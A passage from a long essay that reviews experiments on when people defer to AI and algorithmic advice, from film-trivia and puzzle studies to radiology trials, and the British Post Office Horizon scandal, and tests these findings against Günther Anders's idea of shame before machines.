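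Unlike a cockpit aid, which reports on one aircraft, a chatbot will answer almost any question, whether or not its answer is right. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how this affects people who are free to say they don't know. They ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants, who all answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

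The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns mostly from text, so it was likely to make up an answer. Step 3.5 Flash, the model they used, got the questions wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers counted "I don't know", a blank or random typing as declining, but counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

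In the first experiment, 314 people answered the questions, and some could put each question to the model first. People without the model declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for those with it. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new participants, using stored wrong answers instead. This time people declined 44 per cent of the questions without AI and 3 per cent with it.

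Participants lost nothing for a wrong guess in these two experiments. In the other three, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the second study, 812 people were told this rule only at the start and were asked after each question how confident they were. The researchers worried that asking about confidence had encouraged guessing, so in the third study, with 843 people, they stopped asking and repeated the payment rule with every question. In the fourth, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI answers do above the results on many search engines.

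| | Declined, no payment | Declined, payment | Correct, no payment | Correct, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Study 2, AI on request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3, no AI | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Study 3, AI on request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4, no AI | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| Study 4, AI shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so they must have given up some answers they knew or could have worked out. They were also much more confident. In the second study, without payment, their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 among people who had no AI.

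Payment made people more careful. They consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in the second study, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the third. They also got more answers right when AI was available. In the third and fourth studies, payment led people with AI to decline to answer about six percentage points more often, but they still declined far less often than people without it. None of the three studies supported the researchers' prediction that payment would encourage "I don't know" less when AI was available. As Marcoccia and colleagues point out, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people make fewer errors of commission when they are accountable for their accuracy.

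Under the payment rule, anyone who declined all six questions would have broken even. At the rates in the table, the average participant playing for money lost between 3 and 8 cents without AI and between 36 and 39 cents with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, since nobody told them which answers were right, and chatbots can answer many questions about films. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the one about Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right about the rest. Someone used to such models had reason to expect correct answers, so following this chatbot's advice wasn't necessarily too deferential.

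The effect of payment is harder to excuse, because ten cents gave people no information about how accurate the AI was, yet it made them consult the AI less and do better. So at least some of those who followed it without payment could have been more careful but didn't take the trouble. The experiments don't show whether they were deferring to a machine in particular, because nobody got the wrong answers from a person. A stranger who confidently said that the turtle was green might have overcome just as many doubts.

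### Wrong answers to puzzles

People answer film trivia mostly from memory, but anyone can check the answer to a puzzle by thinking. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles on which people tend to make a particular mistake. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

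In the first of three experiments, 121 people solved the puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself.

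The 80 per cent figure overstates how much people surrendered, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the one people tend to think of first. Many of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. Accuracy is a fairer measure. People working alone got 46 per cent of the puzzles right. With a chatbot available, they got 71 per cent right when it was correct and 32 per cent when it was wrong, a gain of 25 points and a loss of about 14. People with the chatbot were also about 12 points more confident overall, although roughly half of its answers were wrong.

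In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They got fewer puzzles right, but the time limit didn't reliably change how well they told good advice from bad. In the third, with 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, while the others did so 20 per cent of the time. But they still solved fewer puzzles when the chatbot was wrong (46 per cent) than when they had no chatbot (64 per cent).

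That experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which one helped. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback alone. They wrote 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Students answered all 30, then discussed five with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer to a question the student felt unsure about.

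In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser that had always been right changed 95 per cent of students' answers, the one that had been right half the time changed 80 per cent, and the one that had always been wrong changed 61 per cent. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the three figures were 90, 88 and 89 per cent, so an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row changed answers about as often as one that had always been right.

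The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test of the adviser because its last question was one the student had answered correctly and was most confident about. With feedback, 67 per cent of students gave up the right answer when the adviser had a perfect record, and 21 per cent did when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

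The adviser persuaded these students of the truth more often than of a falsehood, but only when they felt sure about the question. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, which usually concerned such a question, it won 84 per cent of its disagreements when it argued for the truth and 57 per cent when it argued for a falsehood.

For Anders's purposes, it matters whether people deferred to a machine or were persuaded by an argument. In the first two experiments, the instructions mentioned only "an advisor" and did not say that it was an AI. In the third, some students had no conversation and only read that "the LLM Assistant" (large language model) gave a certain answer as correct. Only 17 per cent of them changed their minds, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation. If people deferred to machines because of what machines are, more of these students should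 have changed their minds after reading the machine's answer alone, even if they had felt sure of their own.

A fourth experiment compared the AI's advice with advice from other participants. People followed the AI 83 per cent of the time and the human advisers 65 per cent. This result is closer to what Anders claimed than those of the other experiments, but the AI and the human advisers argued in their own words, so people may have followed the AI more often because it argued better.

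### Doctors with a faulty adviser

Doctors have more reason to take care than students solving puzzles on a screen, and they have years of training in the judgment they might hand over. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of the doctors looked at the recommendations.

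Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty ones scored 73 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors did harm only in the three altered cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each of those. This is a large effect for people who had just learned to be critical of AI. But every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the results don't show whether faulty advice left doctors worse off than no advice at all.

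Dratsch and colleagues also compared good advice with bad, but they tested doctors with different amounts of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes their study, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists confidence in the product, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

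| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a great difference, but even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. After ten correct suggestions in a row, a radiologist had good reason to trust the eleventh. The simulation therefore measures how doctors respond to a machine that suddenly gets worse, and a hospital might soon stop using a real product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time.

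*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists more often agree with wrong AI output, and that clinicians defer more when an answer is hard to check. In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect support reduced their accuracy to well below its level without AI. Less experienced clinicians also gain most from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but made no difference to specialists.

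Doctors can also follow AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model as well as their usual resources. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it would have done much better if they had copied its answers.

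Some of these doctors may have stubbornly ignored a chatbot that outperformed them. Others may have got little out of it because they asked it narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case. Either way, the trial doesn't fit the claim that people defer to machines more than the machines' accuracy warrants.

### When people turn the machine down

Long before chatbots, psychologists found that people tend to give advice too little weight rather than defer to it. When people have made an estimate and then hear somebody else's, they typically move only about a third of the way towards it, although moving halfway would usually make them more accurate. Marcoccia and colleagues cite this habit to show how unusual their own results are. But people in advice experiments normally give their own answer first, and many participants in the film experiments probably had no answer to defend.

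In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people can be even harder on algorithms. In several of their experiments, participants forecast how well applicants to a business school would do there. They could tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's, usually their own. People who had watched the model make forecasts chose it less often than people who hadn't, even when they had also seen it make smaller errors than the human. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". People who watched the model saw its mistakes, and they forgave the human's mistakes more readily.

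Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the reverse, which they called "algorithm appreciation". They asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice. Those who believed it came from an algorithm gave the advice an average weight of 0.45, and those who believed it came from other people gave it 0.30. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* reports that people also gave more weight to the algorithm in a crowd-counting experiment where only the label on the advice differed.

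These experiments are the cleanest evidence that people favour a machine because it is a machine. But a weight of 0.45 means that people moved less than halfway to the algorithm's answer. On average they preferred the algorithm's judgment to other people's but preferred their own to the algorithm's, which isn't how someone who had sided with the machines would behave. Logg and her colleagues found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. The preference also did not hold among experts. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and this made them less accurate.

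The findings on aversion and appreciation are compatible, since Logg's participants received advice without learning how often it was wrong, while Dietvorst's saw the model make mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the test with generative AI in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 Americans an AI tool's ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new task that earned them 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

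Those bids are lower than the tools' success rates justified. A tool that succeeds nine times in ten at a 50-cent task is worth 45 cents per attempt, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25. People undervalued the better tool by 18 cents and the worse one by 4. They did bid less for the tool that made more errors, but only 6 cents less, when it was worth 20 cents less. Some caution was reasonable, since they had to write the instructions themselves and might have written them badly. Still, these bids show little sign that people defer to a superior machine.

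The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, because a person would rarely get an easy one wrong. The difference in bids was about a cent and could be due to chance.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments on attitudes to AI, covering 76,142 people, and found a slight aversion on average, of about a fifth of a standard deviation. If responses to the human and AI options each follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that a randomly chosen response to the human would be more favourable than one to the AI about 56 times in 100. Responses also depended heavily on the domain and on what researchers called the AI. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from over 119,000 people and found that acceptance varied with the AI's capability, its role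 and how human it seemed, among other things.

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants to explain when people prefer AI to a person. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each situation and how much the task called for personal treatment. Co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than people and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer a person. According to MIT Sloan, people tended to prefer AI for jobs such as predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting.

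Most of these studies asked people which adviser they would prefer, not how closely they would follow its advice. Someone may tell a researcher that she would rather ask a person, then accept whatever a chatbot tells her about her tax return because no accountant is available at midnight. Some of the apparent conflict between aversion and overreliance probably comes from comparing what people say they want with what they do when they are given an answer.

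### Patients who don't want to be average

Medicine is the clearest case of a task that people think calls for personal treatment. In 2019 Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free assessment of their stress levels. Forty per cent signed up when told that a person would carry it out, compared with about 27 per cent when told that a computer would, although the researchers described both as equally accurate.

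In further experiments, the researchers traced this resistance to what they called "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will treat a patient as an average case and miss what is special about him. People who considered themselves more unusual resisted medical AI more. Participants resisted less when choosing for an average person instead of themselves, when the AI tailored its care to the individual, or when a doctor made the final decision with the AI's help.

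Anders's "malaise of uniqueness", which he illustrated with the dying man in California, was the feeling that one's uniqueness is a defect. Longoni's participants seem instead to have thought that their uniqueness deserved attention, and they turned down a service they expected would not take it into account.

However, Anders and Longoni's team used "unique" in different senses. Anders meant that nobody can replace a person who dies, because there is no second copy. Longoni and her colleagues meant that a patient differs from other patients in ways that matter for treatment. The dying man could, without contradiction, have insisted that his doctor study his particular heart and still have wished there were another one in the storeroom. So the experiments don't refute the malaise of uniqueness, which they were not designed to measure.

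Longoni's findings do count against another part of Anders's account. A person who has adopted the machines' standards should be content to pass for a standard model, as the trainee pilot is when he offers his body to the centrifuge, and shouldn't be offended that a machine might mistake him for one. Yet Longoni's participants objected to that possibility, and the more unusual they believed they were, the more they objected. This sounds much more like pride than shame. They objected less to a machine that treated them as individuals, so their objection was not really to the machine itself.

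Anders could reply that patients cling to their uniqueness because they have lost it everywhere else. That may be true of some, but it explains their pride by a humiliation that nobody has observed. A simpler explanation is that patients want correct treatment and believe, perhaps wrongly, that a computer with the same record as a doctor will be worse for somebody like them.

### Which people, and when

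How far people follow a machine's advice therefore depends heavily on the task. They readily accept its answers on matters of fact or calculation, but are more selective when they think the answer depends on who they are. This fits only part of Anders's story of the electric brain. He expected people to hand over to machines even the questions that calculation can't settle, but the evidence on personal tasks suggests that they are often unwilling to do so.

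People trust a machine less after it makes a mistake, sometimes too much less, but only if they know about the mistake. Dietvorst's participants saw every error. In Jones's experiments, four wrong answers made no difference to students who weren't told the correct ones. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they will seldom notice its mistakes. A person might therefore stop using a weather app after two wrong forecasts but go on trusting a chatbot that has misinformed him about the French Revolution for months.

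Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which doctors and lay people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong advice less if they scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed thinking hard, and more if they trusted AI. Expertise gives people better answers to defend and makes errors easier to spot. But the security professionals kept their own answers too often and were less accurate as a result, so expertise protects people from bad advice partly by making them resist advice in general.

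"People defer to machines" is therefore a poor description of people in general. A person who has no view on the colour of a cartoon turtle, stands to lose nothing and will never learn the answer is very likely to accept what a chatbot tells her. The same person may reject a computer's assessment of her stress and undervalue a tool that works nine times in ten. Whether she defers depends on the question and what she knows about the machine.

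People also differ more than the averages suggest. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never, and they were about as accurate as people without it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found an even sharper division. Its 199 participants received six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a web search. Half the answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded that 82 people checked websites other than AI tools for every question, while 63 never did so. Whether an answer was correct had no detectable effect on whether people checked it.

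People who trusted chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. People who thought a question was too hard for a chatbot tended to reject its answer, even when it was correct. People also agreed with more wrong answers from a friendlier chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, than from a neutral one.

In a study by Yazan and colleagues, 63 people never looked at an ordinary website and 82 always did. Anders wrote about what technology does to everybody, but if shame before machines explained deference, it would have to be much stronger in the first group than in the second. The researchers asked participants how far they trusted chatbots and how well they understood them, and those with more trust checked less. They didn't ask whether anyone felt inferior to a chatbot.

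## Why people defer to machines

Some of the people in Yazan's study never checked a chatbot's answer, and their browsing records don't show why. Anders would have blamed shame. Researchers do not appear to have tested that explanation directly, but they have tested most of the more ordinary ones.

Suppose an insurance clerk checks a program's estimates of what it will cost to repair damaged cars, and accepts nearly all of them, including some that are far too high. She may feel inferior to the program because it was designed and she was born. But she may also have to fill in a long form whenever she rejects an estimate, or the program may word its estimates so confidently that she stops questioning them. She may expect the program to be right, want an excuse in case it is wrong, or have ninety cars to get through by five o'clock. If the form is the reason, she should reject more estimates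 when her employer shortens it, and if the workload is the reason, she should reject more when her employer halves the number of cars. Neither change makes the program worse or gives her less reason to feel inferior to it.

### The work of disagreeing

If clerks accept a program's bad estimates because rejecting one means filling in a form, they should accept more of them in an office that requires the form than in one where they can reject an estimate with a click. Shame would not explain this difference, because the program is equally impressive in both offices.

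In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind with 2,784 people. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to mark the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and put mistakes into some of them. When a figure was wrong, half of the participants also had to find the right one and type it in.

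People who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures and missed more of its mistakes. The researchers assigned participants to the two groups at random, so people who felt inferior to machines were equally likely to be in either one, and the requirement must have caused the difference. But it may have done more than add effort. Someone who suspects a mistake but can't find the right number may accept the AI's figure to avoid being stuck, which has more to do with self-doubt than laziness. Asking people to copy out an unrelated number instead would separate the effect of effort from that of self-doubt.

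The effect was small and did not reduce overall accuracy. People who had to type in a correction also rejected fewer figures that were right. They judged 68 per cent of the figures correctly, compared with 66 per cent for the others, and this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for participants' age, attitudes and other characteristics.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review prepared for governments, cites this experiment as evidence that people correct an AI less when correction takes effort and when they view AI favourably. The original paper supports both claims, but its evidence for the second is weaker. The researchers decided who had to do extra work, but they only measured attitudes, using a survey that 1,230 of the participants had completed a week before the task. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more mistakes and were less accurate,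 but they may also have differed from the sceptics in other ways, such as how much patience they had for reading tables. A favourable attitude also isn't a feeling of inferiority, since people can like an AI simply because it is useful.

Participants' success also depended heavily on the kind of mistake. They caught 82 per cent of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the mistakes that required an understanding of the reporting rules. People may therefore accept a mistake because they can't see it, rather than out of laziness or shame.

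### Confident wording

Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that a fluent answer makes people stop thinking too early. Advice that contradicts people's hunches normally makes them less confident, but the chatbot's wrong answers made participants more confident. Testing the idea would require giving people the same answers in fluent and clumsy wording, which the researchers didn't do.

Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned people to a friendly or a neutral chatbot, and people accepted more wrong answers from the friendly one. Anders's idea of Promethean shame could explain this only if people felt more inferior to the friendly chatbot, which praised their questions. But the machines Anders described made people feel inferior by being cold and exact. Jones's students also deferred more often to a chatbot's arguments than to its answer alone.

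People also seem to pick up confidence from machines. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own judgment moved towards the confidence an AI displayed. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which summarises such an experiment, reports that people who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more sure of themselves after it was gone. Shame should have the opposite effect, because a person who feels inferior to a machine should feel more inferior when it is certain.

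### Expecting the machine to be right

A clerk may accept a program's estimates because she thinks they are better than her own. If so, she should start rejecting them when she learns that the program is often wrong. Anders's theory predicts the same, since she would have no reason to feel ashamed before a bad machine. The two explanations differ only in what they predict about people who consider a program equally accurate. Among these people, Anders's theory predicts that those who feel ashamed will follow the program more closely.

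In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tracked this belief from one decision to the next. Their 240 participants did ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let an AI do it. The AI was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on trips and 90 per cent on pictures. After each round, participants saw the right answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. These estimates were the main predictor of whether they handed the next question to the AI.

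People mostly relied on the AI when they expected it to be right, but they revised their expectations only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence. They also carried their expectations from one task to the next. A person who ended one task ten points more optimistic about the AI began the next three or four points more optimistic. Someone who had just watched it succeed with pictures would therefore trust it too much with grammar, for reasons unrelated to how she felt about herself.

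A machine's mistakes may not change people's expectations, as with Jones's students who got no feedback. In Beck's experiment, the AI's first three figures were all right for some participants and all wrong for others, and this made no difference to how they treated the rest. Those who got the wrong figures may not have realised they were wrong.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes research by Klingbeil and colleagues in which merely knowing that advice came from an AI could make people rely on it too much in risky decisions, even against their own interest. Anders could cite this result as support, because people seem to respond only to the fact that the adviser is a machine. But people also use the label "AI" to judge how good the advice is likely to be, as they do with "doctor". Researchers could separate these two explanations by telling people exactly how accurate each adviser is and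 checking that they believe it.

### Doubting oneself

None of these experiments measured shame or a sense of inferiority. The closest thing researchers have often measured is self-confidence, which is not very close, since a person can lack confidence in their French without thinking any less of themselves as a human being.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used tools such as ChatGPT at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of tasks and said they had thought critically in 59 per cent of them. For each task, they also rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could do it without AI, that the AI could do it, and that they could judge the result.

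Each extra point of confidence in the AI roughly halved the odds that a person reported thinking critically, which would lower a 59 per cent chance to about 42 per cent. Each extra point of self-confidence raised the odds by about 30 per cent, which would lift the same 59 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. So people who doubted themselves reported less critical thinking, but their confidence in the AI made more difference.

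One participant said he didn't trust himself to check grammar, and another said the same about composing legal letters. Lee and colleagues write that such doubts led people to accept the AI's output by default. These are the people in the survey who most resemble Anders's ashamed man. But someone who can't write a legal letter would also accept a draft from a human solicitor, so accepting one from an AI need not involve shame at having been born rather than made.

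A correlation between self-doubt and deference can't show that one causes the other. A worker who is bad at legal letters has reason to doubt herself and reason to use the AI's draft, so her lack of skill could explain both. Or she may have lost her confidence because she has let the AI write all her letters for a year. Lee's survey also asked people whether they had been critical, and those who accept the most errors may be poor judges of that.

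Other studies disagree about how much self-confidence matters. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) describes a chess experiment in which people's self-confidence predicted how much they relied on an AI, but their confidence in the AI did not. Biswas and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They report in their abstract that self-confidence still reduced reliance among people with the same opinion of the AI, but in their introduction that it didn't, so the paper doesn't support either view well.

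Experiments that change people's self-confidence are more useful than surveys. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), researchers helped some participants judge more accurately how likely their own answers were to be right. These participants rejected good advice from an AI less often, although their reliance on it didn't improve in every respect. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports that people who overestimated their own performance relied on an AI too little. A tutorial that corrected their self-assessment helped them, but may have made people who underestimated themselves use the AI less well.

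These experiments suggest that people's opinion of their own ability affects how far they follow a machine, which is a small part of what Anders believed. But the participants learned something about how well they did a particular task, and it is sensible to take more advice after discovering that you are bad at a task. The experiments also dealt largely with people who overestimated themselves, which isn't the problem Anders described.

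*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) fits his account even less well. Participants planned events with advice from an AI, and those who relied on it more became more confident in both themselves and the AI. People who deferred out of shame would be unlikely to gain confidence in themselves.

### Avoiding blame

A clerk who accepts a program's repair estimate can say that she followed the program if the repair turns out to cost half of what the insurer paid. If people defer to machines to avoid blame, they should do so mainly when others might blame them for a mistake and will accept the machine as an excuse. That motive is absent when they are alone and nobody will find out, but shame before a machine should remain.

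People may defer to a machine to avoid blame for their mistakes. When an American bail judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, for example, newspapers may report it. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) cites a study by Alex Albright which suggests that an algorithm's recommendation can protect a judge's reputation after a visible mistake. Judges can use an algorithm for this protection without admiring it. In another bail court that Almog mentions, however, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, so they had probably overruled it too often.

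Almog's own experiment shows that an audience can also make people defer less. He asked 220 people to identify the objects in 50 blurred pictures. After each answer, they saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. They knew that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time. Almog then told each person in a short video call whether they had won a five-dollar bonus, which depended only on whether one randomly chosen answer was correct. Half knew in advance that he would also tell them how often they had switched to the AI's answer, compared with other people.

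When the AI disagreed with them, people who didn't expect this review switched to its answer 79 per cent of the time. Those who expected it switched about seven percentage points less often, and their accuracy was 78 per cent rather than 81. Both groups would have reached 85 per cent by always following the AI. The review could not cost anyone money, but 42 of the 110 people who expected it felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of the 110 who didn't expect it. In an exploratory analysis, the effect came almost entirely from participants who weren't white, but a larger study would be needed to confirm this.

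These participants seem to have relied less on the AI because they were embarrassed to let another person see them relying on it, whereas Anders thought that shame makes people side with machines. Almog told participants that he would review their use of the AI, not their mistakes. If he had told them to expect questions about every wrong answer, they might well have found the AI a useful excuse.

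People can also avoid responsibility by treating checking as somebody else's job. Eleven people in Lee's survey gave this kind of reason, including one who wrote marketing copy with ChatGPT and left colleagues to verify it. They resemble Anders's trainee pilot, who jerked a thumb over his shoulder when asked what would become of him. But the 51 academic reviewers in *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) still considered themselves accountable for their reviews after an AI commented on them. The AI was only commenting on their work, so they had little to hand over to it.

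### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people defer because they see the machine's answer before they have thought, making them think first should make them defer less. Lee and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which "cognitive forcing", such as making people wait before they see an AI's answer, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations of the AI's advice did. Almog cites a similar finding by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, whose participants followed an algorithm more when they saw its judgment before forming their own.

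Shame gives no obvious reason why people would defer less after writing down their own answer. A clerk who records her estimate before she sees the program's makes it easy to compare the two. T., who hid his hands from the machines at the exhibition, would presumably have crossed out his figure and copied the machine's. If people instead keep more of their own answers, much of their earlier deference probably came from not having an answer of their own. Anders could reply that committing to an answer makes a person proud of it, and that this pride outweighs her shame. But if a few seconds' delay is enough to overcome the shame, it is much weaker than the feeling he described.

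A remedy that works is only limited evidence about the cause of a problem. An alarm clock gets people out of bed whether they oversleep from laziness or illness. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to improve reliance helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Deciding before seeing the machine's answer helps people keep their bad answers as well as their good ones, which is a disadvantage when the machine is better than they are.

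### Pressure at work

A person may also follow a machine because someone with power over him has made it risky not to. If this is the reason, he should defer less as soon as the pressure stops, even if the machine keeps improving. In Lee's survey, 44 people said they lacked the time to think critically. One of them, a sales representative who risked losing his job if he missed a daily quota, used AI because it was quick.

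The survey didn't test what happens when a quota is removed. Shaw and Nave's time limit is a poor substitute for a quota, because a participant who runs out of time only fails to solve a puzzle, while a sales representative who misses a quota may lose his income. Laboratories can't reproduce that kind of pressure, or legal pressure, so the best evidence comes from cases where institutions have applied it.

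### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office is state-owned, but self-employed sub-postmasters run most of its branches, often in village shops. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each sale and calculated how much money a branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office held that the sub-postmaster's contract required him to make up the difference.

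Horizon had faults that could make money appear to be missing. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, reported a shortfall of about £2,000 to the helpline and watched it double on the screen as she followed the instructions. She remortgaged her house to pay what the Post Office demanded. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a charge of theft.

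More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office, the supposed victim, investigated and prosecuted most of these cases itself.

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed this requirement, and the courts returned to an old presumption that a machine is working properly unless there is evidence that it isn't. A sub-postmaster who blamed Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, therefore had to find such evidence, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records. Judges who applied the presumption were deferring to a machine because the law required it, and they could do so without having any opinion of Horizon.

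In 2019, after 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

A public inquiry under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office kept up the fiction that the system's data were always accurate. He also found that at least thirteen people may have killed themselves because of the affair.

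Unlike Anders's story about General MacArthur, the Horizon case really happened, and a machine's figures did override what people said. But the people involved had different reasons for going along with the figures. An investigator who believed in Horizon was relying on a machine that he wrongly thought accurate. A manager who knew about the faults was making use of other people's deference rather than deferring himself, because he had no mistaken belief to give up. Admitting the faults would have cast doubt on every earlier conviction. Many sub-postmasters never accepted the figures but paid because they would otherwise have lost their shops. All of them could have acted as they did without feeling inferior to the software.

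The Horizon case caused a great deal of shame, but it was shame before other people. Neighbours who heard that a sub-postmaster had stolen from the Post Office sometimes insulted the family in the street, and other children bullied the sub-postmasters' children at school. A sub-postmaster accused of theft is ashamed because people she has served for years think she is a thief. She would feel the same if the false figures had come from a dishonest auditor, and her shame can begin to ease when a court clears her name.

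Some sub-postmasters came to doubt themselves. Many remembered helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having such trouble, and they wondered whether they were bad at the job. This is the closest the case comes to shame before a machine, but they were comparing themselves with thousands of colleagues who seemed to be managing well, rather than with the machine. It helped them to learn that many of those colleagues had the same trouble.

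### Dawsey's objection

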